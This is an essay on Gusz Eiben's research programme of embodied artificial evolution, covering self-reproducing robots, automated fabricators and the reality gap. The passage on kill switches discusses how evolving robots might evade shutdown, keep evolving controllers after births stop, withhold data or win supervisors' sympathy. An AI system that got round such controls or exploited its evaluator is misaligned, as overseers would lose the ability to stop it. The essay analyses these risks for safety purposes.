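# Gusz Eiben's research program of embodied artificial evolution

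## What embodied artificial evolution is and how it differs from earlier work

Embodied artificial evolution (EAE) is engineered evolution in which physical objects reproduce and compete in the real world instead of inside a computer. Its main advocate is Gusz (A. E.) Eiben, a computer scientist at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, who also calls it the Evolution of Things. Eiben first worked on evolution in software. In an interview with Emil Rijcken, he counts among his contributions a textbook on evolutionary computing, written with Jim Smith, and experiments showing that evolution in software runs faster when offspring have more than two parents. Since about 2011 he has argued that populations of physical objects, especially robots, should evolve too.

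### Evolution in software

Evolutionary computing is a family of search methods that borrow principles from biology. If the task is to steer a small wheeled robot out of a maze, for example, a candidate solution is a string of numbers that sets the connections in the robot's neural network. That string is the genotype, and the resulting controller is the phenotype.

*Evolutionary robotics* (Doncieux, Bredeche, Mouret and colleagues, 2015), a review that Eiben co-wrote, describes the basic cycle. A computer program usually makes the first generation of genotypes at random. It turns each genotype into a controller, lets a simulated or real robot drive for a while, and computes a fitness, for instance from how close the robot ended up to the exit. Fitness then determines which genotypes become parents. Offspring inherit their parents' code with random changes. Mutation alters parts of the code,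 and crossover mixes code from different parents. The offspring go through the same test, and the cycle repeats until a controller is good enough or the budget runs out.

Variation supplies differences, selection favours the useful ones, and inheritance carries them into the next round, so the program needs no theory of mazes. Selection can act on which individuals reproduce and on which stay in the population. In ordinary software, one central loop handles both.

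### From living matter to software to hardware

*Embodied artificial evolution* (Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk, 2012) describes two transitions in evolution, from living matter to software and then from software to hardware. In the nineteenth century, evolution was a theory that explained how life on Earth came about. The first transition came in the twentieth century, when computers made evolution a tool. Eiben and his colleagues expect the second in the twenty-first century, made possible by 3D printing, soft robotics and synthetic biology.

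They also sort artificial evolution by whether the process and its result are digital or physical. Both are digital when a program evolves a schedule or a data model. In evolutionary design, the process is digital and the result is physical, as when a computer evolves the blueprint of a chair or an antenna and someone then builds it. In EAE, both are physical. The scheme has no name for a physical process with a digital result, so they have to deal separately with robots that evolve their own software on board, which come close to this case.

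### The definition, and some cases to try it on

The 2012 definition does not depend on any material. The population could be robots exploring another planet or cell-like structures in a liquid, so long as the system has four properties:

1. It involves physical units, and not only virtual individuals in a computer.
2. It has real birth and death. Reproduction creates new physical objects, and survivor selection effectively eliminates them.
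3. Environmental selection drives evolution, either alone or together with a task-based fitness that the user defines.
4. Reproduction and survivor selection are not coupled. They run without a central main loop, in a distributed manner, and the individuals themselves "decide" when and with whom to mate.

Environmental selection here means that a robot survives if it can keep operating in its surroundings, whatever score a user might give it.

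Eiben and colleagues then qualify this by saying that only the first three properties make a system embodied. Local control of mating fits well with them and is closer to nature, but "in a strictly formal sense, it is not necessary for being embodied". *Evolution of Things* (Eiben, Ferreira and colleagues, 2011), a preprint from the year before, listed local control third without this qualification, and added that the population might therefore grow or shrink by itself. The change matters for later work because Eiben (2021), in *Real-World Robot Evolution*, wants a central facility to build every robot for safety reasons.

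The 2012 paper applies the definition to three design tasks. One is designing a controller for a robot whose body stays the same. An engineer can run the whole evolutionary algorithm on the robot and let controllers compete there. Real driving then determines which controllers reproduce, but they are created and deleted as code on a processor. The paper calls such a system weakly embodied. Evolving a robot's body is strongly embodied, because new bodies have to be physically made and old ones removed. The main difficulty is engineering the birth process.

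Bacteria evolved for a medical or chemical task are also strongly embodied, but the difficulties are reversed. Bacteria reproduce unaided, so the hard part is testing how well they perform the task and making selection depend on the result. Experimenters also have less control over bacteria than over robots. They can swap one mutation operator for another in a robot and, if necessary, design its body and controller separately. A cell's control mechanisms are hard to distinguish from its body, and switching one molecular interaction off and another on can be nearly impossible.

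Livestock breeding is a harder case that shows some looseness in the concept. The preprint calls breeding a special case of EAE, and the 2012 paper treats it as proof that EAE is useful. Cattle are physical, they are born and die, and they have to survive in their environment as well as meet the farmer's criteria. But the farmer picks the mates, so breeding qualifies only because the definition doesn't require local control of mating. The 2012 paper also ends by explaining "artificial" to mean that people engineer both the selection and the reproduction, whereas nature supplies the reproduction in cattle. By that standard, only the robot body fully fits the definition. Breeding is at most half artificial, and so is the bacterium, unless someone gives it reproduction operators that nature lacks.

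### Two older fields with similar names

Evolutionary robotics uses evolutionary computing to design robot bodies, controllers or both. Correia and Christensen note in *Evolutionary Robotics* that it usually produces control systems and less often body plans. Eiben writes in *Real-World Robot Evolution* that the huge majority of publications evolve controllers for fixed bodies on a computer, and that almost all of the few that evolve bodies do so only in simulation.

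In EAE the robots are the population, so testing controllers on real robots is not enough to qualify. Doncieux and colleagues recount that some experimenters in the 1990s already scored every candidate controller on a real robot in an arena, and obtained wall-following and obstacle avoidance. Those experiments evolved a list of programs and used the robot only to test them. *Grand Challenges for Evolutionary Robotics* (Eiben, 2014) describes the change as a reversal, from working in simulation with occasional hardware tests to working in the physical world with occasional use of simulators. EAE is also broader than evolutionary robotics in one respect, since it includes bacteria, chemical systems and passive objects such as jewellery, which need a body but no controller.

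"Embodied evolution" is easily confused with "embodied artificial evolution". In *Embodied Evolution*, Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) put eight small robots in a pen of 130 by 200 centimetres, where their task was to reach a lamp in the middle. Four whole numbers between −8 and 7 set each robot's neural network, which allows 16⁴, or 65,536, different controllers. Each robot kept an energy score that rose when it reached the lamp and dropped a little whenever it broadcast. Robots with more energy broadcast more often. Each broadcast sent one of the robot's four numbers, possibly changed by one, over infrared to any robot within a few centimetres. The less energy the receiving robot had, the more likely it was to replace its own corresponding number with the incoming one.

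Good controller parameters spread among the robots without anyone ranking the robots or pairing them off. The evolved controllers did at least about as well as the best one the researchers could tune by hand.

This system has fully local control of mating, which EAE does not require, but it lacks the physical births and deaths that EAE does require. Watson and colleagues explained that they could not create new robots on the spot, so offspring had to live in existing robots and reproduction consisted of passing on control code. Eiben and colleagues find it ironic that the term "embodied evolution" went to a weakly embodied system, but the term stuck. Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto (2018), in *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics*, define it as evolution that is decentralised, parallel and on-line, meaning that controllers keep changing while the robots work. That definition does not involve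 new bodies, although Haasdijk also co-wrote the 2012 paper.

### Does hardware need new methods?

Eiben and colleagues argue that EAE is a new research program because the craft of designing evolutionary algorithms has to be "reinvented" for it. A programmer can represent candidate solutions in software with any data type and invent mutation and crossover operators to suit, but in hardware every body, and every operator that produces bodies, has to be physically viable. Keeping a software population at a hundred is trivial, whereas a population of robots or bacteria can die out or grow out of control, and the experimenter no longer has a system administrator's powers over it. The real world also brings randomness and dynamics far more complex than anything in a digital environment. Eiben and colleagues conclude that algorithm design will turn into the design of physical processes, where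 the usual division into representation, variation, selection and population management may not apply at all.

People have also run physical systems with ordinary evolutionary algorithms. *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development* (Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida, 2015) describes a robot arm that built small walking machines by hot-gluing cubes together, some wooden and some motorized. Each genotype was a building recipe of one to five steps plus motor settings. The arm carried each finished machine to a test area, where a camera measured how fast it travelled. The algorithm was a textbook one in which the best machines passed unchanged into the next generation, and mutation and crossover filled the other places. Over the course of 500 machines, the designs diversified and the walking improved.

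The algorithm was old, but physical limits constrained the representation. The arm's gripper could lift only 550 grams, or three motor cubes at most, and the structure had to stand up by itself after every building step. A validation check rejected genotypes that broke such rules, including about 19 per cent of random mutants of one-step recipes and 55 per cent of mutants of three-step recipes. *Robotic Invention*, which reports on 500 genotypes and their performance in the real world, also finds that fabrication constraints limit the diversity of shapes, especially in larger structures. These results are good evidence for the claim about physical limits, and also evidence that a researcher can meet those limits with a careful encoding and a filter, without changing the rest of the algorithm.

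The claim about control is weaker. Brodbeck's team ran everything from a central computer and took the machines apart by hand after testing, so their population could neither explode nor die out. A defender of EAE could fairly reply that this was not quite EAE, since speed alone determined which machines reproduced and the environment eliminated none of them. But the 2012 definition permits central control, and any EAE system that uses central control avoids much of the trouble that is supposed to require new methods. The experiment shows little about noise and dynamics because the machines were so simple.

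Eiben has become more cautious. In *Real-World Robot Evolution* he points out that Brodbeck's system used a traditional algorithm, building robots one at a time and testing them in isolation. He leaves open the key question of whether methods from digital evolution will work for real robots, or whether the problem is so different that they will fail. Later in the same paper he recommends several of those methods, including multi-parent reproduction. "Reinvented" was probably too strong. The evidence supports only that the encoding has to change, and that population control becomes a new problem if the designer gives up central control.

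### What the program promises

The engineering case for embodied evolution starts with tasks for which nobody knows what a good robot would look like. Eiben's favourite example is a robot for monitoring rain forest. It might need legs, wheels or both, and it might do better small enough to slip through the vegetation or heavy enough to crush it. Evolution can search the possible designs without an answer in advance, and it can go on adapting them if conditions change. Eiben and colleagues imagine design and manufacture merging into one continuous process, in which new designs go straight into use and the successful ones become the basis for the next. They also expect original designs, based on results from software such as an evolved boom for a satellite and a catalogue of evolved designs that compete with human ones. Those results show that evolution can surprise engineers, but not that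 moving the process into hardware makes surprising designs more likely.

Evolving robots would give biologists a second example of evolution to study, since all life on Earth shares one evolutionary history. Experiments on living organisms are also slow. Doncieux and colleagues cite a study of evolving bacteria that had run for 25 years, and bacteria are among the few organisms that evolve quickly enough for such experiments. A population of evolving robots would be a physical model in which researchers could set the rules of heredity and repeat the experiment. They could ask what the minimum conditions for evolution are, or how likely it is to start. In *Towards Autonomous Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Hart and colleagues also ask how embodied intelligence emerges.

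Biologists and engineers want different machines. Eiben wrote in 2014 that the closest match with biology requires selection by the environment only, with no scoring by users, but an engineer who needs a rain forest monitored will want to score the machines on that task.

### The challenges of 2012 and 2014

The 2012 paper lists six problems that a working system has to solve. The preprint had the first five.

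1. Body types: physical constructs that people can produce and that can reproduce.
2. How to start: a way to reproduce functional parts such as motors and electronics, with inheritance.
3. How to stop: a kill switch.
4. Evolvability and rate of evolution: good progress in real time.
5. Process control and methodology: monitoring and steering evolution while it runs, and freezing it once the objects are good enough.
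6. Coevolution of body and mind, with learning during a robot's lifetime.

Eiben's list of 2014 has three items. He wanted tangible demonstrations of evolution, and offered the list for others to revise.

1. The Robot Kangaroo: an evolved robot with a surprising design.
2. Self-reproducing robots that evolve in real time and real space.
3. Open-ended robot evolution: physical robots that keep evolving in an open environment.

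The lists overlap only partly because the earlier one consists of components and the 2014 one of achievements. Self-reproducing robots would need suitable body types and a way to start, and Eiben expects them to show how bodies and minds evolve together. Open-ended evolution depends on all of that and on speed, since it works only "given enough time". The kill switch and process control have no counterpart in the 2014 list. If anything, steering evolution towards a user's wishes conflicts with open-ended evolution, in which only the environment selects. Neither list has a separate item for the reality gap, the loss of performance when a design from simulation runs on a real robot. Eiben discusses it in 2014 under the challenge of self-reproducing robots and suggests that evolution in the physical world could close it.

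The Robot Kangaroo goes back to the promise of originality and matches none of the six problems of 2012. Eiben observes that the strange animals people have drawn for thousands of years, such as dragons and chimeras, are mostly existing animals combined or exaggerated. He says no one had imagined an animal with a pouch before the discovery of Australia. The kangaroo therefore stands for a new kind of design, and the challenge is to evolve a robot whose body, control system or behaviour surprises us in the same way. The aim is partly practical, since engineers could take such a design apart, work out why it succeeds and correct their theories.

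It is hard to know when someone has done this. Eiben concedes that surprise is difficult and perhaps impossible to define in advance, and that critics may find it too subjective to be useful. He replies that beauty has the same problem, yet Miss Universe contests still take place: "We can't define it, but we'll know it when we see it." A jury can pick a winner without a definition, but its members' surprise depends on what they have already seen, and a researcher can't use it to judge whether this year's robot is more original than last year's.

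Novelty is related to surprise and can be measured. Doncieux and colleagues describe novelty search, which favours candidates whose behaviour differs from what the search has produced so far, and which has repeatedly found better solutions than a search that rewards performance directly. The novelty score depends on which features of behaviour the experimenter chose to record. It also compares a robot with its predecessors in the same search, not with what human designers can imagine, so a design that people have already imagined might still score very well.

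Without an agreed threshold, the challenge may even be too easy. Watson and colleagues reported a "surprising variety" of ways their robots approached the lamp, though each controller had only four numbers. One robot kept looping in the same direction, and another reversed in small arcs to correct its heading. Under Eiben's wording, surprising behaviour is enough, so a lenient jury could have awarded the prize in 2002, twelve years before he announced it.

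## Robots that reproduce and select mates, and how people could stop them

The second challenge on the 2014 list is self-reproducing robots. Eiben asks only for a mechanism that creates a new physical robot from the genetic information of one or two existing ones, and the robots need not build their offspring themselves. Hale, Buchanan and colleagues (2019), in *The ARE Robot Fabricator*, mention modular robots from 2005 that did build copies of themselves, but the copies were exact, so a population of them couldn't evolve.

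### Who builds and who chooses

A robot population can do without people in two separate ways. Its reproduction is autonomous if machines build the offspring without human hands. Its selection is autonomous if no person picks the parents and, in a stricter sense, if no central program picks them either. In *Real-World Robot Evolution*, Eiben sorts evolving robot systems by whether people take part in each process:

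| | People help with selection | No people in selection |
|---|---|---|
| **People help with reproduction** | Type 1 | Type 2 |
| **No people in reproduction** | Type 3 | Type 4 |

His example of Type 1 is a robot breeding farm. To get a robot for the rain forest, engineers would build a mock forest, perhaps in a garden, and steer evolution there until one robot did the job well. They would then stop the evolution, and a factory would make many copies of that robot to work in the real forest without evolving further.

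Eiben's example of Type 4 is a robot colony that makes another planet habitable. Nobody can work out the right body in advance, and conditions may change, so evolution has to continue on site. A production facility would build the robots from a stock of processors, motors and cameras, or from the planet's soil and gases. Robots that couldn't cope with the terrain would be eliminated without any effort from the designers, but the designers would have to decide how robots select mates. Eiben suggests programming them to prefer partners that perform well at the colony's task.

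Eiben describes human help as a shortcut that leaves selection, reproduction and heredity intact. That seems right, but the table classifies systems only by the role of people, not by the role of central programs. In some runs of Brodbeck and colleagues' experiment, the robot arm built its walking machines without human help while a computer picked the parents by speed. By the table's criteria, those runs belong in Type 4 with the planetary colony, although one desktop computer controlled everything. Central control also matters for safety, because people can switch off a central program.

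### From conception to conception

In 2013 Eiben and colleagues proposed the Triangle of Life, a general model of a robot's life. The cycle starts when the robot's genotype is created and is complete when the robot contributes to a new genotype. Eiben's later concept, the EvoSphere, is a habitat with one facility for each of the model's three stages.

The first stage is construction, in a robot fabricator that turns the genotype into a working machine. Eiben considers this the hardest part technically.

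Infancy follows, in a training centre. Crossover and mutation change bodies and controllers at random, so a new robot may have a leg that its inherited controller can't move. It therefore has to learn to walk, avoid obstacles and grasp things, with a camera system or a person giving feedback. Infancy ends with a test. Robots that pass become fertile, and the others are removed for recycling. (Learning also saves time, since trying out a new controller is far quicker than building a new robot.)

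Mature robots live in the arena, which represents the outside world. There they work, try to survive, and reproduce. They may continue to learn, but without supervision.

The ban on infant reproduction is a design choice that not all researchers make. Eiben cites a simulation method by Cheney and colleagues in which a robot with a new body can reproduce immediately and is protected from removal while its controller adapts to that body. Eiben's rule protects the population from untested newcomers, but it would also stop a robot with a promising body from reproducing if it learned too slowly. That robot might survive under Cheney's rule.

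### The robot baby

In *Real-World Evolution of Robot Morphologies*, Jelisavcic, de Carlo and colleagues (2017) took two robots through one cycle of the Triangle of Life. The robots consisted of plastic bricks, motorized hinges and a core with a small computer and a battery. The genotype was a tree with the core as its root, and each further node specified a part and where it attached to the part before it. The team designed both parents by hand. The Spider had 17 blue parts and the Gecko had 13 green ones, so that anyone could see which parts of a child came from which parent.

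Each block took three hours to print, and each robot took about a day to print and assemble. Both robots started with random controllers, which moved each hinge along a repeating curve. A camera 2.5 metres above the floor tracked a marker on each robot, and a server reported how far the robot travelled. The learning algorithm varied the curves and built on the ones that worked best. In the team's tests of this stage, an average of 1.5 motors broke per run. After 30 evaluations, which took 20 to 30 minutes, the robots could cross the arena, though they performed much worse than in simulation.

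For the full cycle, the robots lived in a carpeted pen of 2.2 by 3 metres, which served as both training centre and arena. Two red lights in a corner marked the mating area. The team placed the robots far from it, so only a robot that had learned to walk could reach it. When a robot's light sensor reached 85 per cent of its maximum reading, the robot began to broadcast over the wireless network that it was ready to mate. Once the two robots had exchanged and confirmed their identifiers, each sent its genotype to a server. The server swapped branches between the two genotypes, which were structured as trees, and applied mutation to produce one new genotype.

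The team printed and assembled the child. It had a white core, twelve green parts inherited from Gecko and three blue parts inherited from Spider's leg.

People did all the assembly. There was no mate choice, because there were only two robots and each accepted any partner. The robots could not perceive each other, so they "met" whenever both were near the lights. Both parents passed the fertility test, so there was no selection at any stage, and there was no second generation. Jelisavcic and colleagues say they wanted to demonstrate one reproduction cycle, not an evolving population. They estimated that with more printers a lab could make 100 robots in a month and keep them in an arena of about 80 square metres. They did show that construction, learning and the exchange of genotypes can work together on one physical platform. This meets the reproduction part of the 2014 challenge, which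 also requires the robots to evolve.

### Building robots without hands

The next step was to automate assembly. The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, a collaboration between Eiben's group and teams in York, Bristol and Edinburgh, received about two million euros for this in 2018, according to Rijcken. Its long-term aim was to evolve robots that could clean up nuclear power plants.

The project's fabricator builds each robot from a skeleton and organs. A 3D printer makes the plastic skeleton to fit one genotype. The organs are wheels, joints, sensors and a "head" with the processor and battery. People make the organs beforehand and put them in a storage rack, and a robot arm attaches them to the skeleton. In the 2019 demonstration that Hale and colleagues describe, the arm attached organs and plugged in cables, but a person still had to carry the skeleton from the printer and fit the wheels.

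By 2023 the arm could do those steps as well. *Practical hardware for evolvable robots* (Angus, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) describes how the arm clips the head into the skeleton while it is still stuck to the printer. The arm then uses the head as a handle to pull the skeleton off, sets it on a stand, clips on the other organs, and draws a cable out of each one to plug into the head. The new robot receives its controller wirelessly.

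Evolution can therefore determine how many wheels a robot has and where they go, but it can't produce a new kind of motor. Eiben and colleagues wrote in 2012 that no one knew how to make motors and electronics replicate themselves. The fabricator avoids that problem because people supply it with these parts.

Assembly is also unreliable. *Towards a Unified Framework for Software-Hardware Integration in Evolutionary Robotics* (Buchanan, Le Goff and colleagues, 2024) reports that 11 of 20 assemblies succeeded. The arm relies on stored positions instead of a camera, and it failed to grip a part four times, mostly because people had put parts in the rack slightly out of place. Three more assemblies failed because of cables. One failure can cause others, so a person has to watch. Brodbeck's team reported 95 per cent success, but with much simpler machines.

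Removing robots is less automated than building them. Moreno and Faiña's *EMERGE Modular Robot* (2021) describes a rival design whose modules a robot arm can rearrange, and points out that the way the project's organs latch into the skeleton makes automatic disassembly difficult. A system that has to both build and remove robots can't run unattended if someone must take each dead robot apart to refill the rack.

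### Has anyone joined the three parts?

In 2021 Eiben knew of two working fabricators, Brodbeck's and the project's own, and of no working training centre. He expected both kinds of facility to be integrated with an arena within five to ten years. He told Rijcken that the project was aiming for a breeding farm but that, as is typical of such visionary projects, "we will not make it". He said another four years of funding would be enough.

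Buchanan and colleagues made the closest attempt, in an experiment with four generations of five physical robots each. For each generation, simulation produced 500 designs and a program chose five to be built. Each robot tried 80 variations of its simulated controller, and its score was the share of a tiled floor that it visited with the best variation. The program then ranked the five robots, and mutated versions of the top four started the next round of simulation.

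This loop includes construction, learning and a place for testing, but it has no stage of mature life. The robots did not live together as a population or choose mates. A central program picked the single parent of each new line. Buchanan and colleagues conclude that near-complete autonomy from people isn't feasible yet. Angus and colleagues likewise offer their hardware as a source of lessons, not as a successful system to copy.

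De Carlo's doctoral thesis, *Real Robot Reproduction* (2025), which Eiben supervised, focuses on mating instead. De Carlo had also helped to build the robot baby. In one study, robots shared a simulated space where they could push each other around, and physical distance divided them into smaller mating groups. This changed the course of evolution considerably. The thesis also includes evolution in the real world, but only as a proof of concept. When De Carlo received the degree in April 2025, Eiben's group and its partners had automated most of the work of building physical robots and had studied mating among neighbours in simulation, but had not yet combined the two.

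### From a kill switch to a single birthplace

If someone does combine them, the resulting population of machines will be able to grow without human help. Eiben and colleagues worried about this in 2012, well before anyone could build such a system. They used "runaway evolution" to mean uncontrolled population growth, perhaps with new and unwanted features. One precaution is to keep the population in a sealed facility, as laboratories do with dangerous germs. This doesn't work for robots that have to operate in the open, so they also demanded a kill switch that would let supervisors shut the whole system down.

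They did not say how the switch would work. Synthetic biologists had similar devices, such as genes that make a cell kill itself. But evolution is good at finding solutions that its designers did not think of, and it could find a way around the switch. The 2012 paper calls this the "Jurassic Park problem".

Jelisavcic and colleagues later argued for controlling reproduction from outside the robots. Only a central facility would build offspring, so people could stop reproduction there. Eiben made this a general rule in *Real-World Robot Evolution*. He rejects robotic versions of cell division, egg-laying and pregnancy because robots with those abilities could reproduce anywhere. He also rejects new robots that assemble themselves from autonomous modules, and cites work by Serge Kernbach, his co-author in 2012, as an example of what to avoid. He accepts a small number of fabricators if people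 can shut down all of them.

The rule has several advantages. Mutation can't easily remove a switch that isn't part of any robot's genotype. The facility can also count births, cap them and inspect each new robot before releasing it. The rule restricts little with present technology, because robots can't make motors or processors.

Closing the fabricator is a weaker switch than the one of 2012, though, because it only prevents births, whereas the older version was meant to shut the system down. Eiben conceded to Rijcken that the existing robots might not drop "dead" immediately. If the danger is too many robots, preventing births may be enough, since robots wear out. The robots of 2017 would not have lasted long at 1.5 broken motors per learning run. But if the danger is something the existing robots do, people need another way to stop them.

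Eiben's claim that shutting down the fabricator stops robot evolution holds for bodies, but controllers may continue to evolve. In Watson and colleagues' experiment, eight robots evolved their controllers by exchanging code over infrared, without anyone building a new robot. Mature robots that exchanged code in this way could keep evolving their behaviour in their existing bodies, and could also keep learning. To stop controllers from evolving, the designers would also have to block or shut off the exchange of code.

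Eiben notes that a central fabricator is a single point of failure for the robots. On a breeding farm a technician can repair it, but on another planet one jammed printer could end the colony. Spare fabricators would help, but each would need a working off switch.

In the planetary colony, it is also unclear who would use the switch. A Type 4 system is meant to run without direct human oversight, so people may notice trouble late. Designers could make the fabricator stop unless it regularly received permission from Earth, but then a broken radio link would also stop it. A colony that can put up buildings from local materials could also already do some of the work needed to build a second fabricator. Distance offers some protection, since a runaway population on an empty planet would threaten people much less than one in a forest on Earth.

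Central reproduction conflicts more seriously with open-ended evolution, the third challenge of 2014. Eiben hopes that the robots might form species or even go through something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms about half a billion years ago. But under the rule of central reproduction, every robot comes from a facility that people designed and is made with organs that people supplied. The robots' way of reproducing can't evolve, whereas in nature eggs and pregnancy did. Bodies and behaviour could still diversify a great deal within those limits, so the rule narrows the goal but doesn't eliminate it. Asked how to limit evolution without disabling it, Eiben told Rijcken that he had no answer.

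### Control and responsibility

*Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021), an ethics paper that Eiben wrote with a biologist and two philosophers, describes two dangers besides uncontrolled growth. Robots could evolve harmful ways of doing their task, such as cutting up car tyres for the rubber. They could also come to dominate people by being more capable, even if they did no physical harm. Eiben and his colleagues argue that evolving robots could be dangerous without human-level intelligence, since animals can do plenty of damage in large numbers.

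The paper recommends central reproduction, simulations to forecast the course of evolution, and checks that each new robot has certain built-in values. It considers reproduction outside the facility conceivable but very unlikely. Robots that stop sharing their data seem a more realistic worry, so it suggests a compulsory recorder like those in aircraft. Human supervisors may also be a weak point, because they might grow fond of robots that evolved big eyes or endearing sounds and hesitate to use the switch. This would give such robots an advantage in selection without any of them having planned it.

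Responsibility is also hard to assign. People design the genetic code and the mutation operators, but it is unclear how far they can be held responsible for what emerges many generations later. The paper's standard is that the system should follow human interests, and that at least one person should understand the process and its moral significance. By the paper's own account, nobody yet understands robot evolution well enough to meet the second requirement. The paper also raises the question of whether shutting down an evolving population would be switching off a machine or killing a living being, and warns that people who saw it as killing might be unwilling to do it.

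## The reality gap and the case for evolving real robots

Robots can be evolved in simulation without a fabricator, spare motors or an off switch, so anyone who proposes to evolve real robots has to explain what the hardware adds. One reason Eiben gave in 2014 was that evolution in hardware could close the reality gap, the difference between simulated and real performance.

### Where the gap comes from

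A physics simulator updates a model of the robot in small time steps, calculating the forces at each step from simplified rules for contact, friction and motors. Researchers accept these simplifications because evolution needs many tests, and a more faithful simulator takes longer to run each one. Buchanan and colleagues list errors that earlier projects discovered when they built physical versions of their simulated robots, including wrong friction coefficients, badly modelled collisions between limbs, and motors that behaved differently in reality.

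Selection magnifies the effect of such errors. Suppose the simulator has too little friction, so that a robot dragging its belly travels further than it should. Dragging robots then score well and become parents, and mutation produces even better draggers. After enough generations the whole population may depend on the low friction, which roboticists call exploiting the simulator, and hardly move on a real floor.

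In *The Influence of Robot Traits and Evolutionary Dynamics on the Reality Gap*, van Diggelen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), including Eiben, looked for warning signs of a large reality gap. They evolved a walking controller for each of six robot bodies, with 60 controllers per generation for 100 generations. For each body, they tested the median controller from 31 runs on a physical copy of the robot. They compared the gap with the robot's shape, its movements and the course of evolution. From the results they derived a rule for a new run, which gave a fitness of zero to any robot whose body moved up and down faster than 4 centimetres per second. The rule removes bouncing gaits, presumably because the simulator gets the impacts wrong, but it would also remove a bouncing gait that worked well on a real robot.

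Other remedies have the same drawback. *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations* (Nygaard, Martin and colleagues, 2018) describes methods that model where the simulator goes wrong and steer the search away from those regions. These methods can work, but they restrict the search to behaviour the simulator gets right, which tends to be simple and to lack fast dynamics.

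### The argument that "matter matters"

Eiben proposed to avoid the problem by moving evolution itself into the physical world. His argument takes up only a few sentences, and one step has to be filled in:

1. Evolution in simulation lacks "the richness of matter", a phrase that Eiben takes from Fernando, Kampis and Szathmáry.
2. A design that depends on a simulator's errors fails outside the simulator. (Eiben does not write this, but the argument needs it.)
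3. Evolution in hardware has no simulator to exploit.
4. Therefore evolution in hardware closes the reality gap.

The richness of matter also supports Eiben's claim that evolution in hardware will very likely take a different course and produce different robots, though not necessarily better ones. Fernando and his co-authors say this richness brings both challenges and opportunities, but a small population of fragile robots may face mostly the challenges.

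The claim about failing designs is almost true by definition, but it doesn't establish how many simulated designs depend on errors. If only some do, a researcher can build several of the best and discard the ones that fail.

Hardware evolution also has no simulator to exploit, but the conclusion that it has no reality gap is rather empty. The gap is the difference between simulated and real performance, so it can't exist without a simulation. A robot that evolved on a real floor and crawls at one centimetre per second has no reality gap, but it is still slow.

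There can also be a gap between the place where robots evolve and the place where they work. A real rain forest, for example, may have different mud and plants from the mock forest on Eiben's breeding farm. Nygaard and colleagues state that hardware evolution avoids this gap too if it runs on the unrestricted robot in the environment where the robot will work.

To show that evolving robots in hardware produces better robots than evolving them in simulation, someone would have to do both with the same budget and the same possible bodies, build the simulated winners, and race both sets on the same floor. Two experiments that evolved real bodies come close enough to show what such a race would involve, although neither team ran one.

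### What evolution in hardware has achieved

Brodbeck and colleagues called their robot arm a "mother robot" and presented the walking machines it glued together as a way to avoid the reality gap. They ran five experiments, each with ten generations of ten machines. In every experiment, the speed of the upper quartile of machines rose by more than 40 per cent. On soft foam, the average speed of the best three rose from 2.8 to 6.7 centimetres per second.

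Other runs, on a hard floor and on carpet, did less well. They converged on very simple machines and stopped improving at 2.9 centimetres per second. The best result, 7.2 centimetres per second, came from an experiment in which a person held unstable machines upright during assembly. That experiment also started with previously successful designs, so its higher speed can't be attributed to the human help alone.

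The machines' scores also varied between tests, because no real test repeats exactly. The best machines passed unchanged into the next generation, yet their measured speed there could be quite different. Selection in hardware can therefore favor a machine that had a lucky run, much as selection in simulation can favor one that benefits from the simulator's errors. In one experiment, the team tested each machine five times and used the median score, which reduces the effect of luck but takes five times as many tests.

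The experiment shows that evolution can improve real machines without a simulator. Brodbeck and his co-authors did not evolve walking machines in simulation for comparison. They suggest using simulation in future to pick promising candidates for physical tests.

Nygaard and colleagues avoided building a new robot for each design by using one that can change its own leg lengths. The four-legged robot weighs 5.5 kilograms and has small motors that lengthen two segments of each leg, by up to 25 and 95 millimetres. A genotype consists of ten numbers, eight for the gait and two for the leg lengths. Evolution selected for both speed and stability, first with the joint motors at their optimal 14.8 volts and then at 12 volts, which reduced their speed and torque by about a fifth. The team did three runs at each voltage, with eight generations of eight individuals per run, for a total of 192 tests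 per voltage.

At 14.8 volts, the robot reached speeds of up to 9 metres per minute. When the team ran five of the evolved designs at 12 volts, the slowest hardly changed speed, but the fastest lost 38 per cent. Designs that evolved at 12 volts did about as well as those evolved at 14.8 volts at low and moderate speeds, though they reached only a little over 6 metres per minute. They used an average of 35 per cent of the available leg length, compared with 50 per cent at the higher voltage. Shorter legs work like a lower gear, giving up speed for force, so evolution had adapted the body to weaker motors.

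This is good evidence that evolution in hardware can fit a robot to that hardware, but it is also evidence that it doesn't close every gap. The design that lost 38 per cent evolved without a simulator and for only one voltage. When a robot's motors run directly off a battery, the voltage falls as the battery drains.

The experiment fell far short of the Evolution of Things. Only two numbers described the body, engineers had designed the basic gait, and someone had to step in every one to five minutes when the robot fell or strayed too far. Nygaard and his co-authors left for future work a comparison with random search, which might have done quite well with only ten numbers to set.

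### Different robots have different gaps

The best evidence for Eiben's side comes from the Autonomous Robot Evolution project and concerns how the gap varies. Buchanan and colleagues tested six evolved robots with different combinations of wheels and legs. In simulation the robots were nearly tied, each visiting 14 to 18 of the arena's 64 floor tiles. The team then built all six and ran each one ten times with the controller it had used in simulation.

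On average, the legged robots did better than the wheeled ones. The wheels kept catching on the edges of the tiles, in much the same way every time. The legged robots coped better with the uneven floor but were less consistent. The team then tried 100 random variations of each robot's controller and retested the best one. All six robots improved, and the wheeled ones seemed to improve most.

How much the robots lost between simulation and reality depended on their bodies, so the researchers could not use simulation to tell which robots were better. If every robot had lost 30 per cent, the ranking from simulation would still have been right, and the program would have picked the right parents. The usual methods for reducing the gap don't help much, because they assume a fixed body, and evolution keeps producing new ones.

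Even when robots are tested in the real world, researchers must choose whether to select them before or after they relearn. Selecting these robots before would favour legs, and selecting them after would probably favour wheels. In the project's four-generation experiment, real-world performance with unadjusted controllers rose from the first generation to the second and then fell in the third. Buchanan and his co-authors suspect that the simulation stage had drifted towards robots that transfer badly to reality.

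Six robots on one floor are a small sample, and a simulator that included the ridges between tiles might have revealed the problem with the wheels. Other evidence from Eiben's circle is more limited. In *Size Matters*, Stork, de Regt and colleagues (2025) let evolution choose the length of "bones" in simulated modular robots, then built one high-scoring robot and compared it with its simulated version. One comparison can reveal a gap, but not how the gap changes with bone length.

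### Simulating first and building the winners

The opposing view is that researchers should accept the gap because simulation lets them search much more. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* that evolution without simulation remains "prohibitively expensive for all but the simplest robots", and they give Brodbeck's machines as their example of the simplest.

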